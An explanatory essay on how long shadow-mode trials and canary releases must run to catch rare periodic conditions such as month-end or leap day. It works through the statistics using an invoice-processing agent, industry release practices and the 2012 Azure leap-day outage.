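# How long pre-deployment observation must run to cover rare periodic events

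## What an observation period can and cannot cover

Pre-deployment observation means running an automated system for days, weeks or months and recording its behaviour before deciding whether to trust it with the real task. This period is called the observation window. A long window costs money and delays the system's benefits, so there is always a reason to keep it short. But some conditions occur rarely, such as the end of a month, the close of a financial year, 29 February or a holiday rush. A system can run without fault throughout the window and then fail the first time it meets one of these conditions afterwards.

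Suppose a company wants to process its invoices with an AI agent, a system that acts with little or no human approval of each step. The agent will read incoming invoices, match them to purchase orders, book each to an account and an accounting period, and pay them. Before giving it access to the bank account, the company runs it for 90 days in shadow mode, in which the agent receives the real invoices and logs its decisions while staff continue to pay the bills. The company then compares the log with what the staff did and finds no serious error. How well does that record predict what the agent will do on 31 December?

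Whether an observation period can cover a rare event depends on whether and how the event recurs. A regime is a set of conditions with its own mix of inputs and its own load, and an occurrence is one appearance of it. Month-end, for example, is a regime, and 31 March is an occurrence. Some regimes, such as month-end, year-end and leap day, fall on known dates. Others recur without a timetable, as when a supplier clears a backlog and sends four thousand invoices in an afternoon, or the bank's payment system goes down. Some changes happen only once. For example, a large supplier may replace its PDF invoices with a new electronic format, and the agent then has to read a kind of document that it never saw in the trial.

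### Whether the window contains the event

Suppose a regime comes round every T days, and the window is W days long and opens on a random day of the cycle. If W is shorter than T, the window catches the event only when it opens within the W days leading up to it. An earlier start ends too soon, and a later one has already missed it. So W of the T possible start days will do:

P(the window contains the event) = min(1, W/T)

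A window of W days contains an average of W/T occurrences of an event that recurs every T days, whether W is longer or shorter than T. A 90-day window contains about three month-ends on average, and has a 25% chance of including a year-end (90/365) and a 6% chance of including a leap day (90/1,461). The actual number of month-ends depends on the start date. A trial from 1 July to 28 September contains two, and in a non-leap year, one from 31 January to 30 April contains four.

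The random start is a fiction. It suits the judging of a policy, such as "every new agent gets 90 days", but once a particular trial has a start date the probability collapses to zero or one. A trial that opens on 1 February will not contain a year-end. One that opens on 15 October will contain a year-end and three month-ends, for the same money. For regimes on known dates, then, the choice of start day can matter more than the length, and a company that starts its trial whenever the software happens to be ready is throwing away coverage that it could have had for nothing. (Leap day is the exception, since few projects can wait four years for it.)

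An observation period can't be timed to include an irregular regime. The usual simple model for such regimes is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) used it for software failures. If T is now the average gap between events, the chance of observing at least one in a window of length W is 1 − e^(−W/T). For an event that happens once a year on average, a 90-day window gives a 22% chance, close to the 25% for a year-end. A full year of observation is certain to include a year-end but has only a 63% chance of including the once-a-year event, and it takes three years to raise that chance to 95%.

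For the new invoice format there is no T, and so no window long enough. The supplier had not yet designed it.

### How much a clean record proves

Coverage means only that the company saw the agent at month-end. Estimating how often the agent will fail at month-end requires much more observation.

Say that a month-end goes wrong if the agent makes at least one serious error in that day's run, and that this happens with probability p, independently from month to month. The chance that n month-ends in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails at half of all month-ends still has a one-in-eight chance of getting through three of them clean, so three clean month-ends are poor grounds for thinking that it does not. To rule out a failure probability of p at 95% confidence, the company needs a run of successes so long that an agent with that p would manage it less than 5% of the time. Writing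 α for the 5%, the condition is (1 − p)^n ≤ α, and taking logarithms (both are negative, so the inequality turns round) gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Solving the same relation for p gives the upper confidence bound, 1 − α^(1/n), which is the highest failure probability still compatible with n clean trials. For α = 0.05, the bound is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

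This shortcut is called the rule of three. It became well known through a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and through doctors who repeated its message. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, that record was compatible with a rate of 4 such injuries in 1,000 operations or of 12 in 100. The approximation is close even for modest samples. For 20 cases without an event, Eypasch and colleagues give 15% by the rule and 14% by exact calculation. It is poor for very small samples. After three trials without an event, the rule gives 100%, but the exact figure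 is 63%.

The invoice trial included three month-ends, and the agent handled all three without error. At 95% confidence, its failure rate at month-end could still be as high as 63%. If the trial also included one clean year-end, the failure rate at year-end could be as high as 95%. Showing with the same confidence that the agent fails at fewer than 10% of occurrences takes 29 clean ones, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) is 28.4.

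| Regime | In a 90-day window with a random start | Time to gather 29 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Month-end | about 3 occurrences | nearly 2½ years |
| Quarter-end | 99% chance of one | a little over 7 years |
| Year-end | 25% chance of one | 29 years |
| Leap day | 6% chance of one | about 116 years |

A 10% failure rate is a lenient standard for a system that pays bills. Lowering it to 1% raises the number of occurrences that must be observed to 299, or 25 years of month-ends, and builders of life-critical software want far lower rates.

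People who evaluate AI systems use the same arithmetic, but they can usually repeat a test the same afternoon. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule of three to set its sample size at a few hundred runs for each condition in which it is meant to show a damage probability below 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies learned by trial and error, also calculates how many more runs are needed after a failure. Certifying a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two do. For the invoice agent, which has a looser standard of 10% at 95% confidence, one bad month-end raises the requirement from 29 month-ends to 46, or close to four years.

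A company might try to get round this by fixing the fault and starting the count again. If the fix works, the agent has changed and the new count is valid. If it doesn't, the restarts invalidate the guarantee, because an agent that fails at one month-end in ten will eventually produce 29 clean ones in a row if the count is restarted often enough.

Some statisticians think the approach is too pessimistic. The 95% bound is a worst case and uses only the count, whereas the company presumably also knows how the agent does on ordinary days and how similar software got through the last year-end. Winkler and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for putting such knowledge into a prior distribution, which states how plausible each failure rate was before the trial, and updating it with the data. "It is better to be candid than conservative", they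 write. They also point out that the supposedly neutral priors disagree with one another, and the disagreement is not small at these sample sizes. After three clean month-ends, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely puts the chance of failure at the next one at 20%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for claiming no prior knowledge, puts it at 12.5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several rule-of-three bounds, as the company would if it added separate bounds for month-end, quarter-end and year-end.

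A company that has taken ten similar agents through a year-end should use that experience. But if the trial includes only one year-end, or none, the company's conclusion about year-ends will rest almost entirely on what it believed beforehand, and it would be odd to credit the 90 days of observation with that conclusion.

### A thousand invoices on one month-end

Someone at the company will object that the figure of 29 is based on the wrong unit. Each month-end brings 1,000 invoices, so by this argument the trial included 3,000 month-end tests. All of them were clean, which would put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

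That would be right if invoices failed independently of one another. Some do, as when a smudged scan misleads the agent about one invoice but has no bearing on the next. But if the agent books everything that arrives after the monthly cut-off to the wrong period, it will misbook every late invoice that day, and the thousandth test will add nothing to the first. Clustering is this tendency of exposures (chances to fail, here invoices) within one occurrence to succeed or fail together. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists ways it arises in services built on language models. Requests can share a user, an incident, a stored copy of the documents that the model consults, or a route through the servers, so 2,000 responses may hold substantially less information than 2,000 independent trials.

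Survey statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades, because interviewing everyone in a household is cheap but people in the same household resemble each other. In an extreme example from Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes, husbands and wives are always exactly the same age, so a sample of n couples contains 2n people but only n pieces of information about age. The statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965 for the size of this loss of information. The UN Statistics Division defines it as the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling scheme divided by its variance under simple random sampling of the same number of people.

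For equal clusters the formula is short. Let each occurrence contain m exposures, each with variance σ², and let any two exposures in the same occurrence have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ², which comes to mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Independent exposures would have given mσ². The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is Kish's design effect for clustering, in the form that Lynn and Gabler (2005) restate in the journal *Survey Methodology*, and dividing the raw count by it gives the effective sample size for n occurrences:

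n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0, the effective size is nm and every invoice counts. If ρ = 1, it is n, the number of month-ends; PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a tutorial on sampling from several sites, draws attention to the same limit. For the trial's three month-ends of a thousand invoices each, the range in between looks like this:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound on the share of month-end invoices that fail |
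|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 273 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 39% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

With a thousand invoices per month-end, a correlation of only 0.01 between invoices in the same month-end removes about nine-tenths of the evidence. Adding more invoices to each month-end does little to restore it, because the effective sample size approaches a limit of n/ρ, where n is the number of month-ends and ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.1, three month-ends can provide no more evidence than 30 independent tests, however many invoices each contains.

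Which row of the table applies depends on the type of failure. The UN Statistics Division notes that design effects differ between estimates within the same survey. Similarly, the trial may give good evidence about misread scans, where ρ is near zero, and almost none about cut-off dates, where it is near one. Unfortunately, the errors that make month-end a concern, those of date logic, closed periods and overload, affect many invoices together.

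*A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) shows that Kish's formula, which Kish had proposed on intuition, follows from a statistical model and can be read as a conservative value. This result concerns the variance of an estimate. Applying the formula to a trial without failures is an approximation, for two reasons. A log with no failures has no variation from which to estimate the correlation ρ, so the company has to guess it or borrow a value from another system. The rule of three also depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all, which ρ alone does not determine.

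The effective-sample-size formula can give a bound that is too low. Suppose an agent has a bad month-end 63% of the time, and on a bad one it gets 5% of the invoices wrong, at random. Its overall failure rate on month-end invoices is 3.2%. With a thousand invoices at each month-end, a bad one will almost certainly produce at least one error, so the agent gets through a trial of three month-ends without an error only if all three are good. The probability of that is 5%, so a 95% upper bound should reach 3.2%. The correlation between invoices from the same month-end is 0.019, which gives an effective sample size of 150 and a bound of only 2.0%. Counting month-ends and ignoring the invoices within them is cruder but avoids this error.

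Running more copies of the agent at once does not solve the problem of clustering either. If the company ran a thousand copies side by side for 90 days, it would collect 246 years of running time but observe only the same three month-ends. A canary release, which sends a small share of live traffic to a new version for a limited time, has the same limitation. It can gather many requests quickly, but they all come from the same few days.

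### The mix of inputs, and what happens when it changes

Everything so far has assumed that next year's month-ends will be like the ones in the trial. This assumption is called stationarity, and it means that future inputs come from the same distribution as the observed ones. Stating it properly, or checking it, requires a description of that distribution, which software engineers call an operational profile. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories gave the idea its standard treatment in 1993, as a list of a system's operating modes and operations with the frequency of each. He and Ackerman had defined it in 1989 as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. In an example profile for a telephone product, from a set of slides (Musa 1999), one kind of answered voice call has a probability of 0.18, the same call unanswered has 0.17, and a fax call has 0.15. The probabilities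 of all the entries in the profile add up to one.

Given a profile, the overall failure probability is a weighted average. If regime k supplies a share π_k of the inputs and the system fails on a fraction p_k of them, the total is the sum of π_k × p_k. The weights can affect this total as much as the system does. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. The model would answer 73% of questions correctly for a user whose work is split evenly between the two kinds, and 87% for a user who meets the harder kind a tenth of the time.

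An average over the year can also hide failures that all fall on a rare date. Suppose year-end supplies 2% of the invoice agent's annual work, and the agent gets every one of those invoices wrong and all others right. It is then 98% reliable over the year, but its errors have ruined the annual accounts. Weighting by frequency is sound when failures are scattered and each does a small, separate harm, but it misleads when a rare event concentrates them on one date.

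Musa and Ackerman's method does not depend on the calendar, because they tell testers to select test cases in proportion to the operational profile. A tester who knows that 2% of the work is year-end work can write year-end cases in May. A live trial covers only what happens during one unbroken stretch of the year, while the University of Washington's lecture slide *Operational profiles* defines the profile over the lifetime of the software.

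Short observation windows can still give good predictions for some questions. Musa and Ackerman report work by Dennis Christenson of AT&T on the software in telephone exchanges. Christenson used the problems that customers reported in 13 weeks of beta testing, almost the same length as the invoice trial, to predict how many would appear over a release's two-year life. For one release the predicted failure rate exceeded the actual one by at most 13% after two years, and for the next by 5% after one year. It helped that one of the model's two parameters came from earlier releases, where it had barely changed, and that he was forecasting a total, to which ordinary traffic contributes nearly everything. A company that wants to know roughly how many invoices its agent will get wrong in a year may likewise find 90 days enough, but Christenson could have learned little from his 13 weeks about any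 one date outside them.

Recent work on language models uses the operational profile and inherits its weakness. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that the profile is known and reflects real use, and treats estimating profiles that change over time as a separate problem. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which covers systems of several cooperating agents, estimates the profile from a usage log and carries the uncertainty into the final claim as an interval that narrows as the log grows. This improves on a single guessed set of weights, but only if the log resembles a random sample of future use. A log of 20,000 invoices from February to April gives an estimated share of zero for year-end invoices, and a longer log from the same months would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

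*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent treatment of how long to test an agent. It bounds the probability that the next session will bring a kind of failure not seen before. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound falls below a chosen threshold, and the number of tests doesn't have to be fixed in advance. On about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, with a 10% threshold and 95% confidence, the procedure stopped after 3,045 sessions on average. This works because, under a fixed distribution of tasks, the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only go down as the list of known kinds gets longer, so an earlier upper bound still holds later.

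Li and colleagues write that the problem would be "hopeless" without that property, because past results would carry no information about future ones if the failure probability could change arbitrarily from one test to the next. They do allow the test tasks to differ from the real ones, provided that the developer knows by how much. Each result is then weighted by the frequency of that task in deployment divided by its frequency in testing, and the weights must stay below some fixed limit. For a spring trial of the invoice agent, the weight of a year-end invoice would be 2% divided by zero. Reweighting can correct for a regime that was underrepresented in the trial, but not for one that was absent from it.

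The new invoice format is a harder case because nobody can state even the 2% before the supplier announces it. The company can, however, limit its claim in advance. Zhao proposes that a reliability claim should name the system version, the users and conditions it covers, and the changes that would invalidate it. Zhao's worked example is a customer-support model for billing disputes. Its owner accepts it only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation, and only for a stated period and within stated limits on change. By the zero-failure formula, that requires 119 independent conversations with no serious failures. A busy support desk might handle that many in one morning, which might not fall at a month-end.

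## How long Google watches a canary release

Operators of large web services have little time to test each new version because they release one every week, every day or many times a day. They seldom lack tests, since their services handle 119 requests in a fraction of a second. They use canary releases to decide whether to trust each version. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, describes the method in detail. According to Google, most of its incidents begin with a new program or configuration, and no test environment is identical to real traffic.

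The team installs the new version on a small part of the service, the canary, and leaves the old version on the rest, the control. Both receive live requests. The team then compares them on a few metrics, perhaps a dozen at most. Google prefers the metrics closest to what users notice, such as error rate and response time. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without harming anyone. If the canary and the control perform similarly, the team sends more traffic to the new version, often in several stages. If the canary is clearly worse, the team rolls back to the previous version.

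In Google's worked example, the new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary receives 5% of the traffic. The service as a whole then fails on 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of requests, where a full release would have failed on 20%. On a graph of the whole service that 1% may look like ordinary noise, so the monitoring has to separate the versions. The harm also depends on how long the fault lasts:

failed requests = f × s × λ × t

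Here f is the new version's failure rate, s is its share of the traffic, λ is the number of requests per minute, and t is the number of minutes until the rollback is complete. If there are 60,000 requests a minute and the rollback is complete after half an hour, the full release causes 360,000 failed requests and the canary causes 18,000.

### What sets the length

Google gives no standard duration for a canary, but the release schedule limits how long one can run. A team that releases daily can't watch each version for a week unless it runs several canaries at once. Google strongly advises against running several at once because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals. Without overlap, a team that releases twenty times a day can run each canary for at most 72 minutes.

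A canary must run long enough to receive a representative sample of requests, and the more varied the requests, the more it needs. It must also run long enough to collect its metrics. If a team judges a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, it will blame the new version for errors that occurred before the canary started. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the documentation for the open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends at least 50 data points per metric and suggests three hours as a starting point.

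Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour will miss them. But a busy hour is also when a bad release does the most damage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a deployment on 29 September 2026 that cleared a service's caches (its stores of recently used data) during peak hours in Sweden. Requests the caches would normally have answered went to a service behind them, raising its traffic to about 20 times the usual level. Customers of the region's AI services had intermittent failures for nearly six hours.

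For systems that process long jobs, such as video encoding, Google adds that the canary must last at least as long as one unit of work. A three-day canary of the invoice agent is long enough to cover matching an invoice to a purchase order, which takes seconds, but not taking an invoice on 30-day terms from receipt to payment or completing a cycle of the monthly accounts, which each take a month.

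The list contains no regime longer than a day. A three-day canary that starts on a random date has a 10% chance of containing a month-end (3/30.4) and a 0.8% chance of containing a year-end.

### What the control group corrects

Some teams use no control. They replace the whole service and compare its behaviour before and after, which Google considers risky because so much else changes with time. If the release goes out on a Monday, for example, they may be comparing a business day with a weekend.

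Let b be the old version's failure rate on a given day, and d the amount that the new version adds to it. Comparing the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday gives

(b_Mon + d_Mon) − b_Sun = (b_Mon − b_Sun) + d_Mon

Suppose the old version fails on 0.5% of requests on Sundays and 1.5% on Mondays, and the new version changes nothing. If the team releases on Monday and compares the result with Sunday, the error rate seems to triple, and they roll back a harmless release. For the same reason, a harmful release that goes out on a Saturday can look like an improvement. If a control runs the old version on the same Monday, its failure rate is b_Mon, and subtracting that from the canary's rate leaves only d_Mon, the change due to the new version.

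Spinnaker's documentation recommends using a fresh copy of the old version as the control, rather than the existing production servers. It advises starting this copy at the same time as the canary, with the same size and the same kind and amount of traffic, so that differences such as a cache that has had days to fill do not affect the result. Google also recommends checking both groups against fixed targets, since they may share a database and deteriorate together.

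All this makes the estimate of d_Mon more accurate but gives no estimate of d at month-end. The control ran on the same three days as the canary, so if those days did not include a month-end, there is no month-end data for either group.

For ordinary software, this gap is smaller than it looks. The old version may have run through fifty month-ends, so b at month-end is well known, and a small change to unrelated code probably adds nothing to it. Google recommends small, self-contained releases, which make that assumption more reasonable. But a new invoice agent has no earlier version with a track record, and replacing the language model inside an established agent may change its behaviour on every kind of invoice at once. A team that uses Google's short canaries for such a system lacks the history that justifies their length.

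### Published waiting times

Cloud companies call the pause between one release stage and the next "bake time". Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reprinted an account of its practice by one of its engineers, Clare Liguori, in comments to the US standards agency NIST (AWS, 2021). A typical release starts on one machine, or on a small share of requests, and waits there for at least an hour. It then waits at least 12 hours after the first group of data centres and two to four hours after each later group, and reaches all regions in four or five business days. Some teams also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function. An ordinary AWS release doesn't start at night, at a weekend or on an office holiday, because engineers respond more slowly then.

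Microsoft tells development teams that 24 hours is enough to expose hidden faults in most scenarios if it includes peak use, which for an office product means a full business day. According to an account of practice on Azure, the company's cloud platform, the wait is meant to expose each change to the full range of load, including office workers in the morning and gamers in the evening. AWS waits longest in the early stages, while it is still gaining confidence in the change, whereas Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises longer waits for each successive group, to take in more time zones and patterns of use. Both approaches cover more times of day and more regions, but neither is designed to cover other parts of the month.

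The waits also depend on what is changing. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes the Microsoft network that carries internet traffic to customers' applications. New software for the network rolls out over two to three weeks, and daily updates to its security data wait more than 12 hours. A customer's own configuration change used to go worldwide in five to ten minutes, because customers expect their changes to take effect at once.

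Online experiments, or A/B tests, customarily have a longer minimum length. They show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users, usually to find out which works better for the business. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), a paper from Google, reports that experimenters commonly run them for at least a full week, because people behave differently on different days. A ten-day test would count three days of the week twice and the others once. Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2020), at Microsoft, give two weeks as a typical length for large experiments.

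Observing for whole weeks removes the weekday problem, but *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) points out that short experiments contain too many heavy users, which biases their estimates. Someone who visits every day is certain to appear in a one-week experiment, while someone who visits once every 30 days has a 23% chance. A two-week trial of the invoice agent would have the same bias. It would include every supplier that bills weekly but only about 4% of those that bill once a year, and the annual bills may well be the large and unusual ones.

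Vendors of AI agents recommend similar periods. Freshworks, which sells customer-service software, suggests watching its email agent in shadow mode for a defined period "such as two weeks". Lilly Tech Systems' *Rolling out an agent*, a training page, recommends two weeks of real volume. CallSphere, which sells voice agents, recommends at least a full month for finance work, so that the trial covers the cycles when hard cases occur. These recommendations reflect what sellers consider reasonable, but they aren't evidence that an agent that passes will keep working.

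| Practice | Length | Chance of containing a month-end, with a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's general guidance, per stage | 1 day | 3% |
| AWS, whole release | 4–5 business days | 13–23% |
| Online experiments, customary minimum | 1 week | 23% |
| Freshworks and Lilly Tech Systems, shadow mode | 2 weeks | 46% |
| Tiwari and colleagues, new Azure Front Door software | 2–3 weeks | 46–69% |
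| CallSphere, shadow mode for finance agents | 1 month or more | certain |

Even the longest of these periods may contain only one month-end, and a single clean occurrence proves very little.

tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), a practitioner's guide, offers a better rule, which is to measure the shadow period in coverage and end it once the log shows acceptable behaviour on every meaningful slice of the inputs. The guide expects rare transaction types to take weeks. For year-end invoices the rule could require most of a year, and a company that followed it strictly would have to decide whether it meant it.

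### Rollback in place of a longer wait

An experienced operator might reply that a canary doesn't need to run through a month-end. Brooker (2022), an engineer who writes about large computer systems, argues that the real world is more complex and weirder than even the most ambitious testing programme, so new software will have new flaws regardless of preparation. If that is right, effort may do more good if it goes into recovery instead of waiting. At AWS, the alarm that pages the engineer on duty also starts the rollback, which is often under way before the engineer begins to look at the problem.

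A rough calculation supports this view. Suppose a new version fails on 20% of requests at month-end and the rollback takes ten minutes, which is Microsoft's target recovery time for Azure Front Door. If traffic is even, about one in 22,000 of that month's requests fail. To prevent this by observation, the team would have to hold back every release, including security fixes, until a month-end had passed. A team that releases weekly would otherwise have replaced the version several times by then, and 77% of its versions would never have run at a month-end. Waiting is hard to justify for a web page that the user can reload.

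By the time a month-end fault occurs, however, the canary's other protection, its small share of the traffic, is gone. The team has promoted the new version, so its share, s in the formula, has risen from 5% to 100%. If an operator knows the date in advance, it can restore the protection by lowering the share for that date. The invoice company could give the agent 50 of the 1,000 invoices at its first month-end and leave the rest to staff, regardless of the share the agent handles on ordinary days by then.

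Rollback also has to undo the harm, or at least stop it early. Google's estimate of the harm from a bad canary covers only availability and, according to a footnote, excludes incidents such as data leaks. Microsoft warns that reversing changes to databases and other stored data can be complex. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, a rollback affects later invoices but does not recover the money. Such mistakes also produce no error code to trigger an alarm. An invoice in the wrong accounting period looks like any other until somebody reconciles the accounts, perhaps days later, after the agent has finished the month-end run. Holding the agent's payments for two days before releasing them would make many of its mistakes reversible, and would probably improve safety more than two more days of shadow mode.

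Some failures reach every machine before anyone can react. Tiwari and colleagues recount how, on 29 October 2025, a sequence of customer changes produced faulty configuration data for Azure Front Door. The data went through the staged release and passed every health check because the damage occurred later, in a clean-up task. By then the data had spread worldwide and updated the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for rollbacks. The servers crashed, and reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about 4.5 hours. The Google Cloud outage of June 2025 was similarly widespread.

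Microsoft responded by adding stages and extending the rollout of configuration changes to about 45 minutes. It also made the servers process each change completely before reporting success, so that a fault of this kind shows within ten seconds at every stage. The second measure is more instructive because it makes a short window more informative without lengthening it. It works for delayed symptoms, but a fault in the handling of 31 December produces no symptoms in June. Releasing region by region doesn't help with such a fault either, since the date arrives everywhere within about a day, and rolling back doesn't help if the old version contains the same fault.

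### Rehearsing the holiday peak

Online retailers simulate the November sales in advance to find out whether their systems will cope. The e-commerce platform Shopify (2025) ran five large tests on its production systems between April and October 2025, ahead of the weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. The first two compared the platform with its performance in 2024, and the other three increased the load towards the forecast for 2025. The fourth reached 146 million requests and more than 80,000 checkouts a minute. The fifth reached 200 million requests a minute, the 99th percentile of Shopify's forecast. Most of the tests ran at night, and they were so large that Shopify coordinated them with YouTube.

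The tests exposed faults that normal traffic had not. In the first two, core operations returned errors and checkout queues backed up. The fourth hit limits that triggered an unplanned switch of traffic between regions. Partway through the programme, Shopify added simulated logged-in buyers, who hit rate limits that anonymous browsing never reached. Part of the company's new analytics system had never been through a holiday season, so Shopify had only the simulations to learn from.

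Google Cloud, which hosts Shopify, reports that the real peak was 489 million requests a minute at the edge, the servers that first receive requests. This isn't directly comparable with the 200 million in the largest test. Shopify's edge traffic had already peaked at 284 million in 2024, so the test figure presumably counts requests further inside the system. The edge peak was 172% of the previous year's, while Shopify said its drills simulated 150% of the previous year's load. Load tests depend on forecasts, which can be too low when sales reach a record.

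Checkout kept working through Cyber Monday, the weekend's final day, but many merchants could not log in to manage their shops. Reuters reported that complaints on an outage-tracking site peaked at around 4,000, and PYMNTS's *Shopify Outage Locks Merchants Out on Cyber Monday* puts the disruption at roughly four hours. Shopify blamed the login process but did not say what had triggered the fault, so the outage should not be counted as a failure under load. It does show that five successful rehearsals of a peak did not guarantee a trouble-free one.

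Google has reservations about artificial load because it exercises much of a system's code but few of its possible states, which depend on things like what the caches hold or what a user did a minute earlier. Artificial load may also lack the event that triggers a fault. In a billing system it can be dangerous because it may charge real credit cards, but if testers avoid the code that charges cards, that code goes untested. To simulate month-end for the invoice agent, testers would need invented invoices, a ledger in its month-end state and a bank connection that moves no money.

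Copying live traffic to the new version and discarding its answers, which Google calls teeing, gives more realistic inputs. Shadow mode works the same way. But teeing is often harder to set up than a canary, and the copy can interfere with the original. If both versions share a cache, each reuses answers the other has stored, so both look faster than they are. The invoice agent's trial has a related defect. Staff make the real bookings, so the agent never works from a ledger that contains its own earlier mistakes. Copied traffic is also limited to current events, so to test a month-end in the middle of the month, the company would have to replay old invoices, much as OpenAI replays recorded conversations to a new model.

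A rehearsal counts for less if the system changes afterwards, so operators freeze changes before a peak. Shopify does something similar, finishing every migration and architecture change months before the November sales. But AWS warns that changes pile up while a release window is closed, which makes it more likely that one will cause trouble when the window opens. On 30 September 2026, a temporary restriction on updates to Azure's network gateways expired, and a large number of updates resumed within a short period. Microsoft found that an earlier release had slowed the service that supplies the gateways with their configuration. The slower service could not handle the surge, and customers in 33 regions had intermittent failures for almost six hours.

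## The Azure leap-day outage of 2012

On 29 February 2012, an error in date arithmetic stopped new virtual machines from starting on Microsoft's Azure platform, then called Windows Azure. (A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run several.) The previous leap day, in 2008, came before Microsoft had announced the platform. Azure opened to paying customers in February 2010, and its 25 months of commercial service had not included a 29 February.

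### How the fault spread

Whenever a virtual machine started, a small program inside it created a certificate that the server needed to encrypt the passwords and keys it sent to the machine. According to Microsoft's analysis of the outage, each certificate lasted a year, and the program calculated the expiry date by adding one to the current year. This method works on 1,460 of the 1,461 days in a four-year cycle. On 29 February 2012 it produced 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the program failed to create the certificate and shut down.

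The failures began at midnight Universal Time, or 4:00 p.m. on 28 February on the US west coast. After each one, the server's management software waited 25 minutes for a response from the virtual machine, then reset its operating system and tried again. Microsoft had designed this software to report a hardware fault after three such timeouts in a row if no customer's code had yet run on the virtual machine, because its engineers assumed that a software fault would produce an error report. After 75 minutes, the management software therefore reported a working server as broken.

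Azure grouped its servers into clusters of about 1,000, each with its own controller. The controller took the "broken" server out of service and recreated its virtual machines on healthy ones. This is a sensible response to a broken server, but on leap day each recreated machine needed a new certificate and failed to make one, so 75 minutes later the controller took its new server out of service too. Suppose each server taken out of service had four virtual machines, and the controller recreated each on a different server. One failed start at midnight then removes one server at 1:15, four more at 2:30 and 16 more at 3:45, and by 7:30 the whole cluster is out of service.

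To guard against a cascade, Microsoft had designed the controller to stop all automatic repairs and updates once enough servers in a cluster were out of service, so that staff could take over. Many clusters happened to be updating their software that evening, so they hit the fault immediately and reached this threshold at 5:15 p.m., three timeouts after the fault began. The fault spread more slowly in the other clusters. The coincidence probably helped, because alarms from the updating clusters alerted staff, and developers found the error at 6:38 p.m.

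At 6:55 p.m. Microsoft turned off customers' ability to start, change or stop applications in every cluster worldwide, a step it had never taken before. Most applications that ran on several virtual machines stayed available. During the outage, Microsoft said that under 3.8% of hosted services were affected, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Azure Suffering Major Outage* (2012).

### The second outage

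The developers finished testing a corrected program at 1:50 a.m., installed it in one live cluster by 2:11 and then sent it to the rest. Seven clusters needed a different fix because they had only just begun the interrupted update and had a mixture of old and new software. The team decided to return these to the old version, with the date error corrected. They tried this package on one server, where the virtual machines started and appeared healthy. But it contained a networking component written for the newer version, and nobody had checked whether the machines could reach the network.

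Such an update normally took many hours, because Azure staggered it to keep customers' applications available. This time the team was confident enough to update every server in the seven clusters at once. At 2:47 a.m. the update disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters, including those that the leap-day error had not affected. Azure's own access control and messaging services ran in these clusters, so applications elsewhere that relied on them also failed.

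A corrected package went out at 5:40 a.m., and the clusters were largely working by 8:00, but staff repaired individual servers by hand until the early hours of 1 March. The date error would have stopped by itself at 4:00 p.m. on the 29th, when leap day ended in Universal Time, ten hours before the last repairs finished. Watching the single test server for longer would not have prevented the second outage unless someone had also tested its network connection, which takes seconds.

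### Why a longer trial or more machines would not have helped

Under the coverage formula, a 25-month trial with a random start has a 52% chance of including a leap day (758/1,461). For the actual dates the chance was zero, because a trial that began after 29 February 2008 could not include another leap day before 2012. Microsoft would have had to postpone the commercial launch by two years to observe one first.

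However, this fault appeared whenever a virtual machine started on 29 February, so a single start on one leap day would have exposed it. Ruling out a 10% failure rate takes 29 clean occurrences only when a fault is intermittent.

Comparing the old and new versions in a canary release could not have revealed the error, because both versions contained it. Neither failed before leap day, and both failed in the same way on leap day, so the comparison would have shown no difference. A fixed target, such as a minimum share of new machines that start successfully, would have revealed the problem, but only on leap day.

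Azure's size did not help either, because all the servers went through the same dates. A cluster of 1,000 servers can accumulate more than 2,000 server-years in 25 months without going through a leap day.

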